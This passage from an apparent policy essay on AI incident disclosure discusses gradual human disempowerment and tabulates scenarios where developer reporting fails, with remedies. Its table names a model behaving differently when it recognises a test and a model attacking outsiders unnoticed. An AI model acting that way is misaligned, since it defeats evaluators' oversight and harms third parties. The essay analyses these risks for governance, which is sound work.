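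Reports on loss of control would probably also miss a slow change in the balance of power, because they concern incidents. Stix and colleagues classify scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they would be to stop, but leave out human disempowerment because of its uncertainty. That omission is sensible in a guide to preparing for identifiable threats, but it also shows how poorly such a slow change fits a system for reporting emergencies.

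A permanent loss of human influence through this process is much less certain than companies replacing some workers. People could use AI to organise, understand policy and scrutinise officials. Voters could also tax AI profits, share ownership more widely or reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these remedies depend on the influence people would be losing, so waiting for clear harm could be a mistake.

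Governments would do best here to measure changes in society instead of relying on disclosure by developers. They could track how much national income goes to workers, how much public revenue depends on wages, and how many official decisions AI makes without meaningful human review. Developers could contribute data on which tasks customers give their models, but officials would have to combine it with information from employers, tax authorities and public agencies. If the figures showed people losing influence, governments would respond through taxation, ownership and election law, because withdrawing a model would not solve the problem.

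The following table matches each scenario to the condition for a useful report that fails.

| Scenario | Condition that fails | Best reply | Does it repair or replace disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model behaves differently when it recognises a test | The developer knows the fact | Audits with access to the model's internals; limits on what it can reach | Audits repair it; limits replace it |
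| A model attacks outsiders without the developer noticing | The developer knows the fact; the report is true and timely | Monitoring, audits, whistleblower protection, reports from victims | Repairs it |
| An incident fits no legal category | The rule covers the fact | A duty to report specified events | Repairs it |
| Someone uses a copied, modified or stolen model | The rule covers the model and its user | Tests before release, stronger security, better defences | Mostly replaces it |
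| A small model has dangerous abilities | The rule covers the model | A capability threshold | Repairs it for honest developers that test |
| A covert or military programme, or a country outside the agreement, builds a model | The rule covers the developer | Chip tracking, intelligence, verified treaties | Replaces it, unless a verified treaty covers the developer |
| An ability grows within weeks | The report is timely | Reports triggered by events; pauses agreed in advance | Faster reports repair it; automatic pauses replace it |
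| Leaders use AI to seize power | The recipient has the will to act lawfully | Publication, several independent recipients, shared access to AI | Wider disclosure repairs it; shared access replaces it |
| A government favours speed | The recipient has the will to act | Publication after a short delay, whistleblower protection | Repairs it |
| People gradually lose influence | No developer knows the fact, and no rule on single models covers it | Measurement of society; changes to taxation, ownership and elections | Replaces it |
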